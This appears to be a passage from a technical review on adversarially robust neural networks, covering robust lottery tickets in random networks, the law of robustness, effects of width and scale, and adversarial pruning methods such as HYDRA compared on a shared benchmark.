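In *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021) tested the strong form of the hypothesis under adversarial attack. They kept the random weights fixed and ran edge-popup on images attacked with seven-step PGD, so that the search favoured masks that resist attack. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, they found a subnetwork with 20% of a random ResNet-18's weights. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD was 2.1 points below that of the adversarially trained full network, which scored 81.73% on clean images and 50.19% under attack. They could not find a robust subnetwork by removing whole channels, which fits the theoretical finding that neuron pruning is weak in random networks.

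The ImageNet experiment compared subnetworks of two random parent networks with an adversarially trained ResNet-18 of similar size. The search used a one-step attack for speed. The table gives clean and robust accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained ResNet-18 | 11.17 | 56.25/37.09 | 50.41/25.46 |
| Subnetwork of random ResNet-50 | 9.41 | 53.84/35.24 | 46.36/21.99 |
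| Subnetwork of random ResNet-101 | 10.62 | 60.56/40.65 | 54.84/26.68 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that more overparameterised networks contain more robust subnetworks. Their comparison of ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 suggests this, but ResNet-101 is deeper, not wider, and its subnetwork kept 13% more weights than ResNet-50's.

Their AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 include subnetworks that are closer in size. With about 2.2 million weights each, a subnetwork from a random WideResNet-32 scored 48.90% and one from a random ResNet-18 scored 42.55%. WideResNet-32 is both wider and deeper than ResNet-18, so this comparison doesn't isolate width either. The scores are also erratic, as the WideResNet-32 subnetwork with twice as many weights scored only 43.91%.

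Fu and colleagues also searched for masks in trained parents. Subnetworks of adversarially trained parents were the most robust, followed by those of random parents and then those of parents trained on clean images. HYDRA's experiments also found robust subnetworks in parents trained on clean images. Parents with the same architecture contain the same number of subnetworks, so this ranking must come from the weights. The subnetworks of adversarially trained parents even outperformed adversarially fine-tuned subnetworks of random parents, so adversarial training of the large network adds something that selection from random weights does not.

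Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Binary Models by Pruning Randomly-initialized Networks*, went further and set every weight to +1 or −1 at random. They removed 99% of a ResNet-34's 21 million weights and reached 45.06% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. The full ResNet-34 scored 43.26% after adversarial training with ordinary weights. A narrow dense version with about as many weights as the pruned network scored 42.01%. (The paper's main table gives 38.81%, which the appendix lists as the result for a less favourable shape.)

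Here, a pruned network scored three points higher than one of the same size trained from scratch, although the parent's weights were untrained. But Chen and colleagues gained about the same amount just by replacing a narrow, dense layout with a wide, sparse one chosen at random. So the advantage may come from the layout rather than from choosing the best of many candidates.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues also tried ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, removing 99% of the weights each time, so the target size changed with the parent. Robust accuracy was 39.65% for ResNet-18 and 42.72% for ResNet-50, both lower than for ResNet-34. They did not vary the parent's width at a fixed target size.

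### Finding the good subnetworks

A search may fail to find a good subnetwork even when one exists. Pensia and colleagues could solve their subset-sum problems because they had a trained network to copy and so knew the target value of each sum. Solving them took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores. *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets* (2026) reports solving enough such problems for a network the size of ResNet-50 in about 33 minutes on one ordinary processor, using weights restricted to a small set of values. Without a network to copy, finding the best subnetwork is NP-hard, so no efficient method can always find it unless P equals NP.

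Edge-popup is a practical shortcut, but its success depends heavily on how many weights it keeps in each layer, and the existence proofs don't supply those numbers. *Double-Scoring* (2026) explains that the starting scores matter too, and that finding the right number for each layer usually means trying many combinations, which takes a lot of computation. Even the small digit classifier that Han and colleagues pruned has about seven trillion combinations.

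Liu, Zhao and colleagues varied this allocation while keeping the parent and the total number of weights the same. Their rule keeps a number of weights in each layer proportional to *n*^*p*, where *n* is the layer's original size. With *p* = 1, every layer loses the same share of its weights, and they proved that this gives almost the largest possible number of candidate subnetworks. But at 99% sparsity it leaves the first layer with only 17 weights, and it gave the lowest robust accuracy of the seven settings they tried, 34.57%. With *p* = 0.1, which allows fewer candidates but leaves more weights in the small layers, robust accuracy was 44.88%.

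In the 2019 ResNet experiments, the number of candidate subnetworks also did not predict robustness well. Cutting the first layer to four filters allows 70 choices when the parent has width 2 and 635,376 when it has width 16, and the later layers make the difference far larger. Yet the two parents gave almost equally robust networks. The pruning method ranked filters by the size of their weights and did not compare the robustness of different selections, so it could easily have missed better subnetworks in the larger parent.

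## How many parameters a robust function needs

The selection account requires the parent to contain a good small network. There may be none, because a network can have too few parameters to represent a robust function. A lack of capacity would explain why large networks tend to be more robust than small ones. But it can explain the advantage of pruning only if a pruned network can represent better functions than other networks with the same number of weights.

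Mądry and colleagues argued that adversarial training needs more capacity because the boundary between the classes has to be more complicated. Suppose one class has points at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and the other has a point at (2, 1). A horizontal line at height 0.5 separates them. If an attacker can move each coordinate by up to 0.75, each point becomes a square. The squares don't overlap, but a straight line can no longer separate the two classes. A V-shaped boundary can separate them, but a network needs extra neurons to make the bend.

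Their experiments repeatedly doubled the width of the small digit classifier that Ye and colleagues later pruned. The loss on attacked images fell as the network grew. Among networks trained only on ordinary images, the larger ones also resisted one-step attacks better.

Mądry and colleagues attributed the failure of adversarial training in their smallest networks to a lack of capacity, but pruning larger networks later produced robust ones of that size. A network is too small to be robust only if no setting of its weights makes it robust, and establishing that takes a proof.

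### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a limit of this kind. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of the change in a function's output to the change in its input. Suppose a network should output +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and its answer changes when the output crosses 0. If its Lipschitz constant is 1, an attacker has to move an input that scores +1 by a distance of at least 1 to change the answer. If the constant is 50, a distance of 0.02 may be enough.

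The theorem concerns *n* training examples with *d* input coordinates each, and a family of functions with *p* adjustable parameters. It has three main assumptions:

- The labels contain noise, so even the best possible predictor has a mean squared error of σ² on new data, where σ² is above zero.
- The parameters have limited size, and a slight change in them changes the output only slightly.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which roughly means that every smooth function is nearly constant on most of them. A mixture of several such groups of inputs also qualifies.

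With high probability, every function *f* in the family then satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 \le \sigma^2-\eta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

where η measures how far the training error lies below the noise level, and the symbol ≳ hides constants and logarithms. A training error below σ² means that the function has fitted some of the noise.

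Fitting *n* examples takes about *n* parameters, but according to the theorem, fitting them smoothly takes about *nd*. For CIFAR-10, *nd* is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. If we ignore constants, a network with 50,000 parameters has a Lipschitz constant of at least 55, and this lower limit falls to 1 only at about 154 million parameters.

The proof starts with the exact definition of isoperimetry. For every bounded function *f* with Lipschitz constant *L*, and every *t*,

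$$P\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f| \ge t\big) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\right)$$

where *c* is a constant of the data. With *d* = 3,072, *c* = 1 and *L* = 1, fewer than one input in two million gives an output more than 0.1 away from the average. With *L* = 50, the formula no longer prevents the function from taking the values +1 and −1 equally often.

Suppose that the labels are +1 or −1 at random and *f* has to match all of them. A smooth *f* is nearly constant, so for at least one label, *f* comes close to it on only a tiny share of inputs, roughly exp(−*d*/*L*²). About half of the training examples have that label, and all of them would have to fall within this share. The chance of that is roughly exp(−*nd*/*L*²).

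The chance that at least one function in a family of *N* succeeds is at most the sum of the individual chances (a union bound), which is *N* exp(−*nd*/*L*²). This is tiny unless log *N* is at least about *nd*/*L*². If each parameter can take 1,000 distinguishable values, there are 1,000^*p* functions and log *N* is 6.9*p*. Solving for *L* gives a lower limit of order √(*nd*/*p*).

Bubeck and Sellke also showed that the limit is nearly the best possible. Random inputs on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always more than 1 unit apart, so a function can have a separate smooth bump at each training input, with a height equal to the input's label. Storing the positions and heights takes *n*(*d* + 1) parameters, and the Lipschitz constant stays bounded. Projecting the inputs onto fewer dimensions lets the same construction use fewer parameters, but the function gets steeper at about the rate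 in the theorem.

### The reading of MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared their theorem with the capacity experiment by Mądry and colleagues, in a discussion they call "highly speculative". On MNIST, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. Handwritten digits vary in far fewer ways than their 784 pixels allow, so Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150. Multiplying this by the 60,000 training images gives an *nd* of about 1 to 10 million, which is closer to the observed range than the number of training images alone.

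The pruned networks from 2019 weaken this comparison. At width 1, the same digit classifier has about 13,000 weights, fewer than there are training images, yet it reached 92.16% robust accuracy when pruned from a larger network. This does not contradict the theorem, which is about fitting noise smoothly, not test accuracy. But the jump at 200,000 parameters evidently marks the size at which training from scratch begins to work. That size was also width 4 in Ye and colleagues' experiments.

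By the same reasoning, Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust network for ImageNet, which has 14 million images, needs 10 to 100 billion parameters. Networks trained robustly on ImageNet by 2021 had 100 million to 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because networks were too small. Their estimate depends heavily on the effective dimension, which they took to be about a hundredth of the number of pixel values. They also cited a measured effective dimension of about 40, which would make *nd* only 560 million. Some networks of the time already had that many parameters.

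### What a larger parent adds to capacity

The theorem has a version for sparse networks, which bears directly on pruning. In its precise form, the limit for a dense network with *p* parameters is

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \ge K\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p\log A+\log(4/\delta)}}, \qquad A = 1+\frac{60WJ}{\eta}$$

where *W* is the diameter of the set of allowed parameter values, *J* is the fastest rate at which the output can change with the parameters, and δ is the probability that the theorem fails. *K* collects the constants, including η/σ. If only *s* of the *p* parameters are non-zero, the limit becomes

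$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \ge K\sqrt{\frac{nd}{s\log(pA)+\log(4/\delta)}}$$

The change comes from recounting the functions. There are at most *p*^*s* ways to choose which weights to keep, and about *A*^*s* distinguishable settings for their values. The logarithm of the product is *s* log *p* + *s* log *A*. Each surviving weight therefore contributes log *A* for its value and only log *p*, the logarithm of the parent's size, for its position.

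The table gives the results for a target size of 100,000 weights, with *A* fixed at one million and the small δ term left out.

| Network | Term under the square root | Factor by which the limit falls |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, 100,000 weights | 1.4 million | 1 |
| 100,000 weights, from a parent with 1 million | 2.8 million | 1.4 |
| 100,000 weights, from a parent with 10 million | 3.0 million | 1.5 |
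| 100,000 weights, from a parent with 100 million | 3.2 million | 1.5 |
| Dense, 10 million weights | 138 million | 10 |

Pruning from 10 million weights lowers the limit by a factor of about 1.5, while keeping all 10 million would lower it by a factor of 10. Even 1.5 is an overestimate, because *p*^*s* overcounts the masks. There are at most (*ep*/*s*)^*s* of them, where *e* is about 2.718, and using this count reduces the factor to about 1.2. For the pruned network to match the dense network of 10 million weights under the theorem's own formula, its parent would need about 10^594 weights.

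Holding *A* fixed is a simplification. Bubeck and Sellke's general estimate of *J* for a deep network with *l* layers grows as *p*^*l*, so *A* also grows with the parent. But going from 100,000 parameters to 10 million multiplies log *A* by at most 1.4, and the square root reduces this to about 1.2.

Pruning from a larger parent network therefore adds almost no capacity, so it must help mainly by finding a better function among those a small network can represent. For structured pruning, no theorem is needed to show this, because a pruned network and one of the same shape trained from scratch can represent exactly the same functions.

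This conclusion may not hold for unstructured pruning. The theorem gives only a lower limit, and a particular narrow, dense network may be well above it. A wide, sparse network with the same number of weights could then represent smoother functions. Chen and colleagues' results with random pruning hint at such an advantage, but those networks were sparse from the start, not pruned from a trained network.

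Bubeck and Sellke make a similar point about distillation, which trains a small network to imitate the outputs of a large one. Distillation can improve the limit on the small network's robustness only by a logarithmic factor in the size of the large one, so it cannot get around the law unless the large network is exponentially big. As with pruning, experiments are needed to determine whether distillation helps a small network find a better function.

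### Limits of the law

The law applies only to functions that fit the training data below the noise level. If a simple linear rule generated the labels without noise, a linear model with *d* parameters could fit any number of examples perfectly and smoothly. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of labels in the most widely used datasets are wrong. Bubeck and Sellke tentatively interpret the noise more broadly, as the part of the task that even reasonably good models get wrong.

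The law also doesn't apply to a network that doesn't fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that early stopping prevents this fitting, and that Rice and colleagues had already found early stopping effective in adversarial training. The smallest ResNets in the 2019 experiments probably never came near the noise level, since even the pruned ones misclassified about 35% of clean test images. The law therefore doesn't directly limit their robustness, although the argument about masks still shows that a larger parent adds little choice.

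The law also depends on a limit on parameter size. Without that limit, a single number with unlimited digits could encode an entire function, so the number of parameters would mean nothing. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter, which can become very large. The network fits at least three quarters of a set of random labels while staying less steep than the law would require if it applied without the limit.

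Whether real images satisfy isoperimetry is uncertain. It holds for Gaussian data, for points spread evenly over a sphere or a cube, and for some curved surfaces of lower dimension. Wu, Huang and Zhang dropped the assumption and required only that the inputs lie in a bounded region. They proved a weaker limit:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \eta\sqrt{\frac{n}{p}}$$

By this formula, CIFAR-10 might need only about 50,000 parameters instead of 154 million. Wu, Huang and Zhang think that about as many parameters as examples may be enough, and note that networks with about a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly. But a weaker lower limit doesn't prove that fewer parameters suffice, and if the data satisfy isoperimetry, the stronger limit still applies. Wu, Huang and Zhang's proof also adds up probabilities over all functions in the family, so the choice of a mask would again contribute only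 a logarithm.

They proved a second limit, of order *n*^(1/*d*), that holds for any number of parameters. When enough examples are packed into a bounded space, some with different noisy labels must lie close together, so any function that fits them must be steep. This limit is too small to matter much for images. It is about 2 with 60,000 examples and an effective dimension of 15, and barely above 1 with 3,072 dimensions.

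The Lipschitz constant is also an imperfect measure of robustness. It is the function's steepest slope anywhere, so a network can have a large constant because of a steep region far from any image and still resist attacks on every test image. Conversely, a very smooth function can misclassify new images. Bubeck and Sellke called the relation between their law and robust test error a "fantastic open problem".

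More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, took up this problem. Suppose *f* has training error *R* and Lipschitz constant *L*, and the attacker can move each input by a distance ρ. The attack changes each output by at most *L*ρ, so the error on attacked training examples is at most (√*R* + *L*ρ)². On new data the error can't be below σ², even without an attack. The gap between the two errors is therefore

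$$\text{gap} \ge \sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{R}+L\rho\big)^2$$

If σ² is 0.1, *R* is 0.01 and *L*ρ is 0.1, the gap is at least 0.06. A smooth function that has fitted noise will therefore look more robust on its training data than it is on new data. More and colleagues used this gap to derive lower limits on *L*. The limit for all smooth functions is again of order *n*^(1/*d*), while the limit for those with a small robust error also depends on ρ.

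Neither of these limits contains the number of parameters, which More and colleagues note enters only with extra assumptions, such as isoperimetry. So there is still no theorem that a larger network must have better robust test accuracy. There has been more progress on extending the law to other losses. The original uses squared error, and More and colleagues cite a 2025 extension by Das, Batra and Srivastava to common classification losses.

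### When extra width lowers robustness

Extra parameters make a smooth fit possible, but training may not find it. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) showed that wider networks can be less stable under small changes to their input. They split robustness into two conditions. The network must classify the clean image correctly, and no change within the attack budget can alter its answer. They call the share of images that meet the second condition perturbation stability.

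Their training objective has a separate term for each part:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big( L(\theta,x_i,y_i) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big[L(\theta,x_i+\delta,y_i)-L(\theta,x_i,y_i)\big]\Big)$$

The first term is the loss on clean images. The second is the increase in loss that an attack can cause, multiplied by a weight λ. When λ is 1, minimising their sum is ordinary adversarial training. Most of the experiments used TRADES, a popular method that measures the effect of the attack slightly differently.

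Researchers often choose λ on a small network and then use the same value for large ones. Wu, Chen and colleagues trained 34-layer WideResNets of three widths on CIFAR-10 with the usual λ of 6 and with larger values. The table gives percentages averaged over three runs, under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. The last three rows use the best λ for each width.

| Width factor | λ | Clean accuracy | Stability | Robust accuracy |
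|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.26 | 69.33 | 47.81 |
| 5 | 6 | 84.44 | 68.27 | 54.45 |
| 10 | 6 | 84.90 | 67.25 | 54.18 |
| 1 | 9 | 73.78 | 71.92 | 48.01 |
| 5 | 12 | 81.59 | 72.00 | 55.61 |
| 10 | 18 | 82.21 | 72.04 | 56.43 |

At λ = 6, stability falls as the network gets wider, and the widest network is no more robust than the one half as wide. When λ is tuned for each width, the widest network is the most robust. All three tuned networks have a stability of about 72%, so the wider ones are more robust because their clean accuracy is higher. Tuning also helps under AutoAttack, where the widest network scores 54.73%, compared with 53.08% for the original TRADES model of that size.

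To explain the loss of stability, Wu, Chen and colleagues proved an upper limit on the network's slope that grows with the square root of its width. The proof covers networks whose weights barely move during training. The slopes they measured during training did increase with width, which an upper limit alone doesn't show.

Ye and colleagues trained parents of every width with ordinary adversarial training, where λ is 1. Using the same λ for every parent may underestimate how robust the widest can be. In the experiments by Wu, Chen and colleagues, raising λ from 1 to 2 increased the widest network's robust accuracy from 50.12% to 55.78%, while the narrowest gained at most 1.3 points from any of the values they tried. It is unknown how much of this improvement would remain after pruning. In the 2019 ResNet experiments, a much more robust parent made almost no difference to the width-1 network.

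In some models, greater width reduces robustness even after adversarial training has found the best weights. In *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, Hassani and Javanmard (2022) calculated the exact robust error of a network with random, fixed first-layer weights and trained output weights. The inputs are Gaussian, a linear rule generates the outcomes, and the attacker can move each input a limited distance.

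Without an attack, the error is lowest when the number of neurons, *N*, is infinitely larger than the number of examples, *n*. With an attack, the best *N* is often finite. For example, when ε was at most 0.5 and the outcomes had no noise, the best network had more neurons than examples, but widening it further raised the error. When the outcomes were noisy, ε was 0.1 and there were at least ten examples per input coordinate, the best network had fewer neurons than examples.

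When ε was 1 or more, the trained network did worse at every size than a model that always outputs zero. This is a very strong attack. At ε = 1 without noise, it can shift the output of even the exact rule that generated the data by as much as the outcomes normally vary, so that rule does only as well as the model that always outputs zero.

Hassani and Javanmard also question whether fitting the training data exactly is a good goal. A robust model may have to accept errors on the original examples to do better in the region around them, and a small model that accepts those errors can have a small Lipschitz constant. This is compatible with the law of robustness, which concerns only functions that fit the noise. Their setting also puts wide networks at a disadvantage, because extra neurons add random features instead of learned ones, and the linear rule doesn't need a hidden layer.

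Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, tried to reconcile the conflicting results. They studied how much the output changes on average when an input moves in a random direction. For a network with *l* layers of *m* neurons, *d* inputs and *o* outputs, their upper limit on this change, per unit of distance, is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{l^3m}{d}}\;e^{-m/l^3}+\sqrt{\frac{o}{d}}$$

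This assumes that the starting weights are set by He initialisation, a common method, and move little during training. The first term rises with width until *m* reaches *l*³/2, then falls towards zero. The formula leaves out constants, so the turning points of 32 neurons for four layers and 256 for eight are only rough. Greater width therefore harms robustness at first, then helps it, and no longer matters in very wide networks. Zhu and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in fully connected networks on MNIST with widths from 16 to 16,384.

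The effect of depth depended on the starting weights. With He initialisation, deeper networks were less stable. With LeCun initialisation, which uses smaller starting weights, each added layer multiplies the limit by about 0.7, but such deep networks are hard to train. In two-layer networks whose weights moved a lot, greater width always made the output more stable early in training.

An average over random perturbations can hide a few directions in which the output changes sharply, which are the ones an attacker uses. Zhu and colleagues also tested only networks without adversarial training. Their analysis helps explain why theories of width disagree, but it is weak evidence about the large networks used for robust pruning.

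### Robust accuracy, model size and data

The largest experiments show that robust accuracy usually rises with model size if the amount of data and the training settings change to suit it. Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images. They fitted the robust loss with a formula of the kind used for language models:

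$$\text{loss} = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{b}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training images, and *a*, *b*, α and β are positive constants. *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. When the artificial images are of high quality, extra compute is best used to increase *N* and *D* at about the same rate. When the images are poor, more data helps less, and most of the extra compute is better used on a larger network.

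The study's best network reached 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack. The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, however much compute is used. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time.

Part of the remaining 10% is due to flaws in the test. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three people the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. If people classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%. The researchers judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and some of these clearly showed a different one. Adding parameters cannot make a network reliably give such images their original labels.

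The formula also shows how training data can make up for a smaller network. Halving the network from the best combination for a given amount of compute, and training it on more images, gives the same loss for about 10% more compute. At these sizes, then, training a smaller network for longer instead of starting with a larger one takes little extra compute. But the first term depends only on *N*, so once that term alone exceeds what the target loss allows, no amount of data is enough. The smallest network in the study was more than 100 times the size of Ye and colleagues' width-1 ResNet, so the formula may not hold for networks that small.

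*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared many existing image models and found that attacks succeeded less often on larger ones. The fitted success rate falls by 13.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, from about 34% at 100 million to 21% at a billion. But the attacks were random noise, masks, added objects and altered images, none of which searches for the worst change to a particular input. The models also differed in their training data, so size may not be the only cause.

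A model can also use more computation when it answers, without having more parameters. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested this in models that take both images and text. Extra computation that improved results on clean data did not necessarily help under attack, but it made models much more robust when training had prepared them to apply their safety instructions to attacked inputs.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much computation it takes to defend language models of different sizes. It adversarially trained spam classifiers built on the Pythia models until a strong gradient-guided attack succeeded at most 10% of the time. The total included the computation for finding the adversarial examples. According to earlier work that the paper cites, larger models need fewer adversarial examples, but each round of training takes more computation. When training used a weaker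 attack based on random tokens, no model reached the 10% target.

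## How the choice of weights to remove affects robustness

If a larger parent adds almost no capacity to the pruned network, any benefit of pruning must come from which weights survive and their values. A poor pruning rule can lose that benefit. Magnitude pruning selects weights only by size, which is a poor guide to how an attacker could exploit them, so it can turn a robust parent into a fragile small network.

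A made-up network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, shows how this happens. Input *a* is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, while *b* is normally 0. Three hidden neurons compute *a* + 4*b*, *a* − 4*b* and *a*, with no activation function, and their output weights are 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9. An attacker can change each input by 0.3. The table gives the network's score for an example of the positive class, so a negative score means the example is misclassified.

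| Output weights kept | Function | Score without attack | Score under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3*a* + 0.4*b* | 3.0 | 1.98 |
| Neuron 1 only | 1.1*a* + 4.4*b* | 1.1 | −0.55 |
| Neuron 2 only | *a* − 4*b* | 1.0 | −0.50 |
| Neuron 3 only | 0.9*a* | 0.9 | 0.63 |

The parent network is robust because the strong responses of neurons 1 and 2 to *b* nearly cancel. If only one output weight is kept, magnitude pruning keeps neuron 1's and removes neuron 2's, so nothing cancels neuron 1's response. Keeping neuron 3, which has the smallest weight, gives the only robust small network. All the networks are perfect on clean inputs, so a test without an attack would not reveal the problem. Fine-tuning could repair some of the damage by shrinking the response to *b*, but in a real network this gets harder as fewer weights remain.

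### Pruning with an adversarial loss

The method in *HYDRA*, by Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, chooses the mask by its loss under attack:

$$\min_{m \in \{0,1\}^p,\; \|m\|_0 \le k} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta\odot m,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stays fixed at the parent's trained values. To find the mask, HYDRA trains a score for every weight, as edge-popup does in random networks. Each training step works as follows:

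1. The network uses only the weights whose scores have the largest absolute values. Every layer keeps the same share of its weights.
2. PGD attacks this smaller network.
3. Gradient descent adjusts all the scores to reduce the loss on the attacked images.

After 20 passes through the data, the highest scores determine the final mask. Adversarial fine-tuning then takes another 100 passes.

The scores need a good starting point. For weight *i* in a layer where each neuron has *n* inputs, HYDRA sets

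$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{6}{n}}\;\frac{\theta_i}{\max_j|\theta_j|}$$

where the maximum is over the layer. A filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels in 64 channels has 576 inputs, so no score in that layer starts above 0.102 in size. Because the scores are proportional to the weights, the first mask is the one that magnitude pruning would choose, and the search improves on it.

The next table gives clean and robust accuracy for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is measured against a PGD attack with 50 steps, ten restarts and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The parent network, before pruning, has 82.7% clean accuracy and 51.9% robust accuracy.

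| Method | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 80.5/49.5 | 78.9/48.7 | 73.2/41.7 |
| Magnitude pruning | 78.8/47.7 | 76.7/45.2 | 63.2/34.1 |
| HYDRA with random starting scores | 74.8/45.2 | 72.5/42.3 | 65.4/36.8 |
| Trained from scratch | 74.7/45.6 | 71.5/42.3 | 34.4/24.6 |

HYDRA and magnitude pruning start from the same parent and fine-tune in the same way, so the gap of 7.6 points at 99% pruning comes almost entirely from the mask. HYDRA's search for a mask adds only about a tenth to the total training time. HYDRA removes the very smallest weights, but it also drops some large ones and keeps some smaller ones in their place.

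Networks pruned from random starting scores kept trained weights from a large parent and were fine-tuned, but at 90% and 95% they were no more robust than networks trained from scratch. A large parent therefore doesn't help if the mask is bad enough. Sehwag and colleagues describe random starting scores as even worse than training from scratch, but at 99%, where the table shows the best of four random schemes, they were 12 points better.

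The network trained from scratch is probably a weak baseline at 99% sparsity. The appendix describes such networks as sparse from the start, not narrow and dense, but does not specify which weights were set to zero. If every layer lost the same share, the first layer kept about 17 of its 1,728 weights, so at least 47 of its 64 filters had no connection to the image. Choosing carefully which weights to keep matters a great deal under those conditions, so the 17.1-point advantage over training from scratch may owe much to a bad arrangement of zeros in the baseline.

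HYDRA's lead over the ADMM method of Ye and colleagues was smaller. When both methods started from the same VGG-16 parent, HYDRA's robust accuracy was higher by 0.7 points at 90% removal, 1.1 at 95% and 3.8 at 99%. Better selection doesn't prevent large losses on harder tasks. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, a ResNet-50's robust accuracy fell from 32.0% to 21.4% when HYDRA removed 95% of its weights, and to 19.6% with magnitude pruning.

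Removing 90% of the weights lowered WideResNet-28-10's robust accuracy by only 0.3 points, while the narrower WideResNet-28-4 lost 1.4 points according to the paper's text and 2.0 according to its main table. The wider network had about six times as many weights both before and after pruning, so its smaller loss cannot be attributed to the size of the parent alone.

Sehwag and colleagues also checked whether PGD overestimates the robustness of pruned networks. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.3% for the parent and 44.8% for the network with 95% of its weights removed, each a little under four points lower than under PGD. The gap between these two networks is therefore nearly the same under either attack. Sehwag and colleagues did not report the same check for the network trained from scratch.

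### Robust subnetworks in fragile parents

The choice of mask can also make a subnetwork robust when its parent is not. Sehwag and colleagues took a VGG-16 trained only on clean images, with 95.0% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at 8/255. They used the adversarial loss to choose which half of its weights to keep, and did no fine-tuning. The subnetwork had 43.5% robust accuracy, compared with 51.9% for a full network after adversarial training. Choosing a mask with an adversarial loss is evidently a powerful form of adversarial training, even though it only sets weights to zero.

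The reverse is also possible. Selecting half the weights of an adversarially trained parent for clean accuracy produced a subnetwork with 94.1% clean accuracy, compared with the parent's 82.7%. The paper does not give the subnetwork's robust accuracy, but such a large gain on clean images suggests that the mask undid much of the effect of adversarial training, and that a subnetwork does not always inherit its parent's robustness.

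The effect was similar for certified robustness. In randomised smoothing, a network classifies many noisy copies of an image, and the size of the majority is used to guarantee, with high probability, that small changes to the image won't change the prediction. A subnetwork of the adversarially trained parent reached 63.6% certified accuracy for perturbations of up to 2/255, compared with 61.1% for a full network trained for smoothing.

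All these subnetworks kept half of the weights. When there are far fewer weights to choose from, the mask is less able to change what the parent learned, and fine-tuning matters more.

### Testing the methods on equal terms

The benchmark by Piras and colleagues helps in judging HYDRA's lead, because they ran the 11 methods with usable code on the same datasets, architectures and sparsities. They tested the resulting 168 pruned networks with AutoAttack. The benchmark left out the 500,000 extra images, labelled by a model, that were used to train HYDRA's original CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for six ways of removing individual weights.

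| Method | ResNet-18, 90% removed | 95% | 99% | VGG-16, 90% removed | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 45.40 | 45.69 | 45.50 | 42.83 | 41.21 | 42.02 |
| FlyingBird | 46.49 | 46.10 | 42.02 | 43.95 | 44.47 | 40.49 |
| HYDRA | 43.34 | 42.45 | 38.80 | 43.81 | 42.61 | 35.56 |
| ADMM | 43.68 | 42.56 | 37.21 | 39.92 | 38.44 | 31.30 |
| Magnitude with LAMP | 42.19 | 39.94 | 36.98 | 40.12 | 37.81 | 33.07 |
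| Magnitude | 39.69 | 37.57 | 30.04 | 35.54 | 32.47 | 27.52 |

With 99% of weights removed, HYDRA came third of ten methods on ResNet-18 and fifth on VGG-16, not counting the two versions of magnitude pruning. It led ADMM by 1.6 points on ResNet-18, compared with 5.5 points in the original paper. At 90% and 95% removal, ADMM was very slightly ahead on ResNet-18.

The two leading methods, HARP and FlyingBird, let some layers keep a larger share of their weights than others. HARP trains a score for each weight, as HYDRA does, and also learns how much to remove from each layer. FlyingBird, from Chen and colleagues, removes and restores weights during a single training run, so it doesn't need a fully trained parent network.

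LAMP isolates the effect of these shares by still removing the smallest weights but setting a different share for each layer, without extra training. With 99% of weights removed, it improved on plain magnitude pruning by 6.9 points on ResNet-18 and 5.6 on VGG-16. HYDRA's lead over plain magnitude pruning was 8.8 and 8.0 points, so better layer shares alone recovered most of it. Much of the damage that magnitude pruning does to robust networks therefore comes from removing too many weights from particular layers, rather than from choosing the wrong individual weights.

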